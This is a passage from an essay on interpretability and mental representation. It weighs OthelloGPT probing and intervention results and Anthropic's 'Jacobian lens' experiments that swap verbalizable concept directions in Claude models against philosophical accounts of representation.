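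*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the common view that OthelloGPT first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Earlier studies also found evidence that the activations linearly encode which discs each move flips. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers trained on more than one version of the game. A probe trained on positions from one version could steer the network's play in another nearly as well as that version's own probe. This supports Yetman's point about generality, because the same directions seem to help the network play under different sets of rules.

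By Harding's criteria, the probes establish that the network carries information about the board, and the interventions are good evidence that it uses that information. The interventions fall short of her full test in one respect, because flipping one disc should leave the readings for all the other squares, and for anything else the network uses, nearly unchanged. A vector added at all eight layers may change them more than that.

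Every such intervention shows that the state can be wrong, because it creates an error. After the change, the activations represent a disc as "mine" when the actual list of moves makes it "yours", and the network then chooses moves that may be illegal in the real game. An error that occurred without intervention would be more interesting. At its best, the network makes an illegal move about once in ten thousand tries. If a probe found a disc wrongly encoded in one of those cases, and correcting the encoding made the move legal, that would be a natural case of misrepresentation by Harding's definition.

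The answers to the horse problem mostly agree here. The training objective rewarded legal moves, and the rules make legality depend on the discs and on whose turn it is. Shea can therefore say that the state's correlation with the board explains the network's success. A test of expectations gives the same result, since altering the state leads to predictions that fit the altered board. Two boards can allow the same next moves but have different discs, and a probe that reads nearly every square must usually tell them apart. This counts against the objection that the state represents only which continuations are legal and that "board" is our gloss.

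### States that a model can put into words

In the Othello work, the researchers chose the labels and had to guess that "mine" would work better than "black". In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which takes the labels from the model's own vocabulary. They looked for internal states that a model could put into words if the occasion arose, so the user of these states is the model itself.

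Their method measures how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's final layer, at the same word and at later ones. For one prompt, a matrix of partial derivatives gives the answer. Averaging it over a thousand prompts produces

*J* = average of ∂*h*final / ∂*h*,

where *h* is the vector in the middle layer. Combining *J* with the model's last step, which turns vectors into scores for words, yields one direction for every word in the vocabulary. Moving along the direction for "spider" makes the model, on average over many contexts, more likely to say "spider" now or later. The averaging is supposed to separate a general readiness to use the word from whatever one prompt happens to demand. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the *Jacobian lens*, and mostly applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

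They first tested the model's reports by asking it to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model said "Rugby". To check that these directions were special, they took concept vectors found by another method and split each into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder.

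The model also used the same states in reasoning it never wrote down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" at an intermediate step. If "spider" is swapped for "ant", the model answers 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such a swap changed the top answer to the intended one 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the swap to "ant" did not work simply by inserting "6" as well.

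Several operations could also use the same state. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Across sixteen such operations, on countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The swaps worked poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere, or because the directions for number words don't match how it stores numbers.

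For Harding and Yetman, the most informative results are those where a swap had no effect. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Over eight passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in all these tasks, although only some of them depended on it.

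Harding makes representation relative to a task, which handles this case well. The state bears the same information throughout, but the model uses it to name the language and not to continue the text. Yetman would have to say which Spanish-related behaviour the state enables, and writing Spanish is surely the most obvious example. Yetman can still say that the state represents the language, because it enables *some* robust behaviour. That is a fair summary of what the state does, but a researcher who relied on it would predict the wrong result for the continuation.

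A line-length task separated the two kinds of processing further. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer to 65 but not where it broke lines. So the model must have had the length in some form all along, and made a verbal version only when asked about it.

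The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. The evidence comes from the company that built the models. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the research while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions. The paper borrows the idea of a shared "workspace" from theories of consciousness but takes no position on whether models have experiences.

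When the model itself uses the state, it can make a kind of error that the Othello network couldn't. After the researchers replaced soccer with rugby in the model's state, the model answered that it had thought of rugby. This was true if the answer was about the model's state when it answered, but false if it was about the sport the model had originally picked. In the second case, the swapped state caused the model to misreport its own choice.
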